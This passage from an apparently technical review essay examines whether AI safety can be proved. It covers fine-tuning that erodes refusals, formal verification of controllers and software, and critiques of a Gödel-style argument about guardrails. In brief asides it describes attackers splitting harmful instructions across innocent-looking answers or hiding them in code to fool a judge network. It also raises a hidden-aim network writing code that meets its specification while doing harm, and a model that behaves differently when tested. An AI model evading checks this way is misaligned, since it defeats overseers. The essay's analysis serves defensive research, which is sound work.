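Gradient descent with tiny steps gives $dx/dt=1+cy$ and $dy/dt=cx$. At first $x\approx t$, so $dy/dt\approx ct$ and $y\approx ct^2/2$. The safety loss is therefore

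$$\frac{k}{2}\Big(\frac{ct^2}{2}\Big)^2=\frac{kc^2t^4}{8}.$$

With $k=100$ and $c=0.1$, it is about 0.125 at $t=1$ and 2 at $t=2$. Doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16.

Removing the $y$ part of every update would prevent this by keeping $y$ at 0. The paper's theorem covers training without projection, so it does not show that projection methods such as GuardSpace fail. These methods can still fail if the set of safe weights is curved. Suppose the safety loss is $\tfrac{k}{2}(y-\tfrac{c}{2}x^2)^2$, so the safe weights lie on the curve $y=0.05x^2$. At the starting point, $F$ is the same as before, and all three conditions hold with the same $\gamma$.

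| Safe weights | Training | Safety loss at $t=1$ | Safety loss at $t=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line $y=0$ | unrestricted | 0.125 | 2 |
| Line $y=0$ | $y$ held at 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Curve $y=0.05x^2$ | unrestricted | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |
| Curve $y=0.05x^2$ | $y$ held at 0 | 0.125 | 2 |

On the curve, projection causes the damage and unrestricted training happens to avoid it. The third row also shows that the quartic law does not follow from the three conditions alone; it needs a further condition that limits how the safe weights curve. The proof approximates the safety loss with an error that can be as large as a multiple of $t^3$, which is larger than any multiple of $t^4$ for small $t$. An appendix extends the law to sensitive subspaces that rotate during training, provided the coupling is strong enough, but its proof leaves out the same error.

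### Assumptions and experiments

The main theorems assume that the starting model is optimal for every alignment skill, meaning that its response probabilities exactly match the ideal ones. Under this assumption, the safety loss starts at zero and no small change can reduce it. No real chatbot meets this standard, so a real model may have room to improve. On one task, GuardSpace produced fewer harmful answers than the original model, 1.2% against 2.4%. A second appendix replaces optimality with a weaker assumption, that the safety loss is at least the Fisher estimate minus a third-order error. This still excludes models that fine-tuning could immediately make noticeably safer.

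The theory also describes smooth, continuous training over a short time, whereas developers take finite steps with more complicated optimisers.

The experiments test parts of the theory on two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B. The estimated Fisher matrix had a few large eigenvalues and many small ones, as the first condition requires. Some of this was inevitable, because an estimate from 100 examples can have at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues. *SafeAnchor* gives better evidence, from 500 examples. About eight directions accounted for 90% of the total in each layer's add-on weights, while a random subset of training data gave a nearly flat spectrum.

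The researchers then multiplied each model's total weight change by the Fisher matrix to get an "overlap score", an estimate of the damage. The score mostly separated harmless datasets from harmful ones when they trained all the weights, but not when they trained only LoRA's add-on matrices. Not every dataset did harm. On a scale from 1 to 5, Llama's harmfulness was 1.11 before fine-tuning and 1.10 after LoRA training on mathematics.

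None of these experiments measured the coupling $\gamma$ or checked whether the loss grew as $t^4$, so the central prediction remains untested.

### Following the subspace or limiting the position

If the sensitive directions move, a defence can try to track them. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) explains that SafeLoRA projects an update once, after training, while AsFT constrains every step. Zhang and colleagues compared both with GuardSpace on three tasks and found that constraining training throughout worked better than correcting the result afterwards. The average share of harmful answers was 40.5% with ordinary LoRA, 17.6% with SafeLoRA, 8.1% with AsFT and 2.4% with GuardSpace.

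SafeAnchor recomputes its sensitive directions after each new subject, and *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) proposes a safety penalty whose Fisher weights are updated every 50 steps. After training on medicine, law and programming, SafeAnchor kept a safety score of 85.2, compared with 43.6 for ordinary training. It still scored 80.1 without recomputing the directions, so most of the benefit did not depend on tracking changes in the safety subspace. *LSSF* (2026) reports that this subspace stays largely unchanged during fine-tuning. SafeAnchor's score still fell by about two points per subject over the next two subjects, to 81.6.

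A locally invariant domain, the certified region of weights described earlier, avoids the problem because it limits where the weights can be, while a check on the first update limits only their initial direction. In the two-weight example with safe weights on the line, suppose we accept a safety loss of up to 0.125. Every point with $y$ between −0.05 and 0.05 meets that limit, so clipping $y$ to that range keeps the loss acceptable however long training lasts and whatever path the weights take.

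Keeping the weights inside a certified box limits how much the network can learn. With safe weights on the curve, one certified box lets $y$ range from −0.025 to 0.025 and $x$ from −0.71 to 0.71. Training would increase $x$ indefinitely, but it has to stop at 0.71, even though there are safe weights further along the curve. The restriction is much more severe in real networks, and Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues have certified only small networks and final layers.

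GuardSpace is in some ways a compromise between the two. It also limits the position of the weights to a flat set, on which the model processes the sampled prompts as it did before. The set is unbounded, and the method works for models with billions of parameters, but it gives no certificate for any other prompt.

### Damage in the late layers

Guo, Chen and colleagues instead argue that the fine-tuned model still represents a harmful request as harmful, but that those representations no longer lead to a refusal. They decoded the activations of each layer as if it were the last. In the fine-tuned model, the signal for refusing still rose through the middle and late layers, but the signal for complying rose earlier and went higher.

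Just ten safety examples brought the share of unsafe answers back to 0%. Starting each answer with words such as "I'm sorry" cut the share from 85.7% to 34.9% without changing the weights. A model that had lost the relevant knowledge would probably need more than this to recover.

Their causal test is harder to interpret. They copied activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, and at the final layer this restored 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusing over complying. But almost no computation remains after that layer, so the copy would restore nearly everything no matter which layers fine-tuning had damaged. The results at earlier layers are more informative. Copying there restored less, which means the later layers of the fine-tuned model were still turning the safe model's activations into compliance.

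This fits part of the Alignment Instability Condition. Guo, Chen and colleagues selected harmless examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety, but fine-tuning on 100 of them still led to unsafe answers more than half the time, so avoiding an initial conflict was not enough. In both accounts, safety also depends on few directions, and the drift into sensitive directions could occur in the late layers.

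The two papers disagree about how sharp the curvature is when fine-tuning starts. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* places alignment in directions of sharp curvature. Guo, Chen and colleagues found that safety training made the Fisher matrix about a hundred times smaller in most layers, and that fine-tuning then made it 11.2 times larger in one part of the last layer. If we reduce $k$ from 100 to 1 in the two-weight example, the predicted damage at $t=1$ falls from 0.125 to 0.00125. We could then badly underestimate the danger by measuring the Fisher matrix before fine-tuning.

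The sharpening may also be an effect of lost refusals rather than their cause. The estimate of sharpness uses the gradient of the log-probability of a fixed refusal. In the one-weight model, the square of that gradient is $(1-p)^2$, which grows a hundredfold as the probability of refusing falls from 0.99 to 0.9. Any process that made refusals less likely would therefore raise the estimate.

Current methods for certifying regions leave most of the room for change in the last few layers, but if those layers are the fragile part, a box that preserves refusals might have to be especially narrow there.

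### An experiment that could decide

A sudden rise in unsafe answers cannot confirm the quartic law. A model switches from refusing to complying when one signal overtakes the other, which looks abrupt even if both change steadily. To test the law, researchers would have to record the safety loss itself at short intervals. Doubling the training time should multiply the early loss by about 16 if curvature causes the drift, or by about 4 if the first update already overlaps with the sensitive directions.

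They could also estimate $\gamma$ before training. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* calls the necessary second-order analysis computationally prohibitive, but the product $Hg$ requires only two gradients, one at the starting weights and one after a tiny step. Dividing their difference by the step size gives $Hg$ up to sign. The theory would gain support if this estimate predicted which harmless datasets do the most damage.

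Three more training runs on the same data would distinguish between the explanations. The first would project every update away from the original sensitive directions, the second would do the same but recompute those directions at each step, and the third would freeze the late layers. If only recomputing preserved refusals, the sensitive directions must have changed. If freezing the late layers preserved refusals while the model still learned its new task, that would support the routing account. If refusals disappeared in all three runs, neither account is right about which weights matter.

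## Can the safe property be written down?

Experiments on fine-tuning measure safety with proxies, such as how often a model refuses a list of harmful requests, but a proof requires an exact definition of safety. Every guarantee discussed so far depends on either a set $S$ of acceptable outputs or a failure measure $\phi$, which someone has to define. If nobody can, better verifiers and better theories of training won't help. Researchers also disagree about whether the network is the right thing to prove safe, since a developer could instead prove properties of the software around it or the code it writes.

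### A controller that stays safe for unlimited time

Engineers already have a definition of safety for some physical systems. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer) introduces VerSAILLE, a method that transfers an existing safety proof from control theory to a neural network. Its running example is a car following another car that drives at constant speed. The network reads the gap $p$ and the closing speed $v$, and at least every $T$ seconds it chooses a relative acceleration $a$, where $a=-B$ is full braking. The car is safe if $p$ always stays above zero.

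1. Engineers prove the safety of a *control envelope*, a rule that permits several actions in each situation. They write the proof in differential dynamic logic, a formal language for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion.
2. The proof supplies an *invariant*, a condition that holds at the start and continues to hold as long as the controller obeys the envelope.
3. A tool called ModelPlex turns the envelope into a formula that is true exactly when an action is permitted in a given situation.
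4. A network verifier searches for a situation that satisfies the invariant but in which the network chooses a forbidden action. If there is none, the safety proof carries over to the network.

A simplified version of the car shows what the formula looks like. Under full braking, the car covers $v^2/(2B)$ of the gap before it stops closing in, so the invariant is $p>v^2/(2B)$. As long as the car is still closing in after $T$ seconds, an action is permitted if the invariant will hold then too:

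$$p-vT-\tfrac12aT^2\;>\;\frac{(v+aT)^2}{2B}.$$

Suppose the gap is 25 metres, the closing speed is 10 metres per second, $B=5$ and $T=1$.

| Chosen acceleration | Gap after 1 second | Closing speed after 1 second | Gap needed for braking | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 17.5 | 5 | 2.5 | yes |
| 0 | 15 | 10 | 10 | yes |
| 1 | 14.5 | 11 | 12.1 | yes |
| 2 | 14 | 12 | 14.4 | no |

If the network never outputs a forbidden action, the invariant still holds at its next decision and the same argument applies again, so the guarantee has no time limit. Tools that track the network and the car together, step by step, can prove safety only for a fixed period, which Teuber and colleagues say is usually seconds rather than hours.

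Ordinary network verifiers accept only linear conditions, but this formula contains a squared term. A companion algorithm, Mosaic, replaces the curves with straight-line approximations, runs an ordinary verifier, and checks any apparent violation against the exact formula.

The main test was on a system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. It has a separate network for each previous advisory, and Teuber and colleagues analysed eight of them for intruders in level flight. They proved that the networks used after "do not climb" and "do not descend" were safe, taking about 20 minutes for each. The other six were unsafe, with between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of counterexamples. In one case, the system told the pilot to climb and then reversed its advice, which led to a near-collision six seconds later.

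Even the two successful proofs are narrow. They leave out "clear of conflict" advisories, and a less thorough search found failures in both networks when the intruder was climbing or descending. The method also proved that an airship controller was unsafe in large parts of its input space, because unlikely winds could defeat it. The controller's very good average performance in practice had hidden this problem. Teuber and colleagues say the main obstacle to further case studies is a shortage of neural controllers that are safe for unlimited time.

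### Why physics supplies the specification

In the car example, a person only has to write down that the gap must stay above zero. The equations of motion turn this into a test of every action. This works because two numbers describe the whole situation, the equations connect an action now to the gap later, and everyone agrees on what a crash is.

The proof also holds only under the model's assumptions, one of which is that the front car's speed is constant. If the front car brakes, the theorem no longer applies. Engineers can instead assume that the front car may brake at any rate up to some maximum, but the following car then has to leave a longer gap.

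A chatbot's developer has no equations like these. If a user asks how much of a medicine is dangerous, whether the answer causes harm depends on who is asking and what they do next. No known formula connects the answer's wording to an injury.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose "guaranteed safe AI", an approach that builds guarantees for AI in general from the same three parts as the car example: a world model, a specification of which effects on the world are acceptable, and a verifier that certifies the system relative to both. For the car, the world model is the equations of motion, the specification is the condition $p>0$, and the verifier is the engineers' proof combined with a network verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI systems to help build all three parts.

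Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work of this kind through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the programme is developing languages in which people, and later AI systems, can write world models, specifications and certificates that a computer can check efficiently. Active projects include one at Oxford on the formal certification of AI agents.

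ARIA now describes the goal as using "fleets of AI agents" to model and verify critical software and physical systems, and it has opened a funding track for cybersecurity. Under this plan, the controller or program has to be safe, and the proof need not cover the large network. The controller or program is usually far smaller than the network and does a job that engineers can describe. The AI agents can be unreliable because someone checks the certificates they produce.

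### People, cells and open roads

The best-known critique is Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols with complete rules, and that physics, chemistry and biology don't have such rules. Even if they did, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough to derive strong guarantees. Dickson therefore expects, at best, guarantees about rough approximations of the physical world over short periods.

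VerSAILLE partly answers the point about short periods, because an invariant holds for as long as the model remains valid. A rough model can also support a sound proof if it allows everything the real system could do, even if it also allows some things the system couldn't. Part of ARIA's programme aims to "over-approximate" real systems in this way.

A cautious world model can make a system useless, though. Suppose a delivery robot's model lets a pedestrian move in any direction at up to 3 metres per second. This assumption doesn't depend on what the pedestrian intends, and it covers nearly everyone who is walking. But after ten seconds the pedestrian could be anywhere within 30 metres, so a robot that plans that far ahead would never enter a busy street. A more useful robot needs a model of what pedestrians are likely to do, and that model can be wrong.

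The safe property is even harder to write down in biology. A machine that makes DNA to order must never produce a dangerous virus, but whether a new sequence is dangerous depends on how it behaves in cells, how immune systems respond and how people spread it. Nobody can derive all that from the sequence. A developer could require every order to match a list of approved sequences, which is easy to state and prove. The machine would then be safe if every sequence on the list is safe, but researchers couldn't use it to make sequences that aren't on the list.

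On an open road, the developer may not know what the model should include. The equations for the two cars have no term for a ladder that has fallen off a truck, so the car could stay within its envelope and still hit it. A common proposal is to compare the world model with observations while the system runs, and to switch to a simple fallback when they disagree. A fallback is easier to find for a car, which can brake, than for an aircraft, which can't stop in mid-air. The monitor also has to detect the ladder, probably with a camera and another neural network, which brings back the problem of writing a specification in pixels.

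The critique is strong where harm depends on how people or living cells respond. It is weaker where engineers can put bounds on a machine's surroundings, as they can for power grids and aircraft controllers but not for a general-purpose chatbot. Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal is most convincing where such bounds are possible.

### Proofs about 123 software libraries

Software verification has recently progressed in cases where the specification already exists. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a project with the company Theorem in which the language model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by *fuzzing*, or running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes.

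In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proved property is that for every input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The proofs cover 239 entry points that the fuzz tests already used. They apply to the compiled code, the instructions that a processor runs, and assume a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system.

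OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains that the project produced this specification by automatically converting the existing fuzz tests into formal statements. A fuzz test checks that the program doesn't crash on the inputs tried, and the new theorem states that it doesn't crash on any input up to the size limit. While attempting the proofs, Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

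The proofs total about 180 million lines, or roughly 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) notes that formal verification used to be too expensive for almost everyone. Experts took years to verify the seL4 operating-system kernel, an earlier landmark with only about 8,700 lines of C code. The new approach is also spreading to more common hardware. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof that covers an entire Linux program compiled for x86, the instruction set of most desktop computers.

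### What cheap proofs change

Machine-written proofs spare people the work of finding a proof, at least for this kind of software. Kleppmann (2025) had expected this in *Prediction* because a small, trusted program can check each proof. If the language model writes an invalid proof, the program rejects it and the model tries again.

The checker doesn't test whether the theorem states the intended property. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example in which a language model had to formalise the claim that if $3^x=5$, then $3^{x+2}=51$. The claim is false, since $3^{x+2}=9\times5=45$. But the model declared $x$ to be a whole number, and no whole number satisfies $3^x=5$, so the theorem is provable whatever its conclusion. A safety theorem could fail in the same way if its world model accidentally ruled out every dangerous situation.

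Such errors are common. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which 89.5% of an AI agent's formal versions of graduate-level mathematics compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. In another benchmark, models from leading laboratories wrote descriptions of real software systems that scored near 100% on syntax but about 46% on agreement with the code. Language models can draft specifications, but someone still has to check them.

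Many software rules are never written down. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines a logic bug as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how a program should work. For example, a shop's website might let a customer use the same refund code twice. The program doesn't crash, so a proof that it never crashes would still hold.

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, argues that correctness becomes harder to define as software gets closer to its users. Keles compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. People can state some requirements for a good seat, but no formula covers all of them. Keles also objects to the phrase "formally verified software", because a proof covers only particular properties. A chatbot is almost entirely user interface, so by Keles's argument its correctness would be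 especially hard to define.

The choice of formal language can also limit which properties can be written down. Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, asks which properties the specification language TLA+ can't express. A TLA+ formula describes one run of a system at a time, so it can't directly state a property that compares two runs, such as "the model behaves the same whether or not it is being tested."

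There may also be no short proof to find. Programmers write loops and checks for reasons, and a proof about the program can often follow those reasons. The work on compact proofs suggests that much of a trained network's good behaviour may have no short explanation, even in a one-layer model. Automation helps when a proof exists but is too tedious for people to write, or when a machine can spot an explanation that people missed. It doesn't help if every proof is about as long as checking all the inputs one by one.

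For many tasks, a developer could avoid the problem by proving something about the network's output. Kleppmann would rather have an AI system prove that its code is correct than have people review the code. With a good specification, developers don't need to understand the network that wrote the code. However, a network with a hidden aim could write code that meets the specification but does harm that the specification doesn't cover. This approach also offers little for conversation or medical advice, because nobody can specify what the output should be.

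### A theorem about safeguards

Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no fixed set of rules for arithmetic can prove every true statement about numbers. Perhaps the safety of an AI system is also unprovable. In June 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a mathematical result in Gödel's tradition, which it presents as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems (NIST, 2026). Others drew a stronger conclusion, such as TIC's en la Web (2026) in *NIST acaba de demostrar matemáticamente que tus guardrails de IA siempre fallarán* ("NIST has just proved mathematically that your AI guardrails will always fail").

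An earlier version of the proof appears in Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*. It considers a system that accepts text prompts and contains information its owner wants to protect. A policy forbids some prompts, and a *checker*, which stands for any safeguard that runs on a computer, accepts or rejects proofs of statements about them. The theorem is that for every checker, there is a true statement about forbidden prompts that it can never verify. The argument adapts a 1974 result by Gregory Chaitin:

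1. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because adding a harmless sentence to one gives a longer one.
2. Only finitely many programs have at most $n$ bits, and each prints at most one prompt. So for infinitely many forbidden prompts $x$, it is true that every program that prints $x$ is longer than $n$ bits.
3. Suppose the checker could verify this for some $x$. Then we could write a program that goes through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until it finds such a case, and prints that $x$.
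4. This program consists of a fixed part plus the number $n$, which takes only about $\log_2 n$ bits. If the fixed part has 10,000 bits and $n$ is a million, the total is about 10,020 bits. A program much shorter than $n$ therefore prints $x$, which contradicts the verified statement.

The proof works only if the checker is sound. A second theorem covers prompts of limited length. A fixed filter can then receive only finitely many prompts, but Vassilev points out that there are far too many to test.

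The unprovable statement concerns the length of computer programs, not whether a prompt is harmful or whether a filter blocks it. It therefore doesn't support Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will get past any policy. A counterexample is a bank's chatbot that answers only 100 approved questions, matched word for word, and blocks everything else. Infinitely many prompts are forbidden, and some facts about the programs that print them are unprovable, as the theorem requires. But no forbidden prompt gets through, and anyone can prove this by reading a few lines of code.

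Gödel's theorem is limited in the same way. It implies that some truths cannot be proved from any fixed set of rules, but mathematicians can still prove that there are infinitely many primes, and Claude could still prove that particular libraries don't crash. Even a theorem that no fixed set of safeguards stops every attack on every system would not rule out proving a particular property of a particular system.

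The practical advice is still sound, for reasons that have more to do with language than with logic. Vassilev gives the request "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks", which could come from a historian, a student of cryptography or a thief. If the request is acceptable from one person but not from another, a rule that looks only at the words can't be right for both. Vassilev also acknowledges that there is no universal definition of good and bad behaviour for language models, and therefore works with whatever policy an organisation chooses. The problem of specifying safe behaviour would remain even if every true statement had a proof.

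### One agreed specification

An agreed specification for one harmful behaviour of a language model would do more to settle the dispute than another general argument. For example, a developer could make "never gives useful help with making a nerve agent" precise today by training a second network to judge answers and defining $S$ as the set of answers it rates harmless. This definition is exact because the judge is a mathematical function. But a proof would then show only that the judge rates the model's answers harmless, including any harmful answers it rates wrongly.

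Researchers could test such a definition before anyone attempts a proof. Chemists who haven't seen the definition would label a large set of conversations by whether they would help someone make the weapon. The set would have to include conversations that attackers wrote to exploit the definition, for example by spreading the instructions over several innocent-looking answers or putting them in code. If one fixed definition kept matching the chemists' labels as the attacks improved, that would weaken the sceptics' case. If every version failed within weeks, that would be good evidence that this behaviour can't be specified through the text alone.

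World models allow a similar test. Their builders could state in advance how often they expect reality to depart from the model, then check that rate against a system in use. By the rule of three, a claim of one departure per million steps would need about three million independent steps with no departures to support it. If a model passed this test in a hospital or on public roads, that would be strong evidence against Dickson's argument.

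Harmful actions are easier to define than harmful words. "The agent never transfers money without a signed approval" is nearly a formal specification. An ordinary program between the agent and the bank can enforce this rule, and the methods used on the 123 libraries may be able to verify that program, whatever the network inside the agent does.
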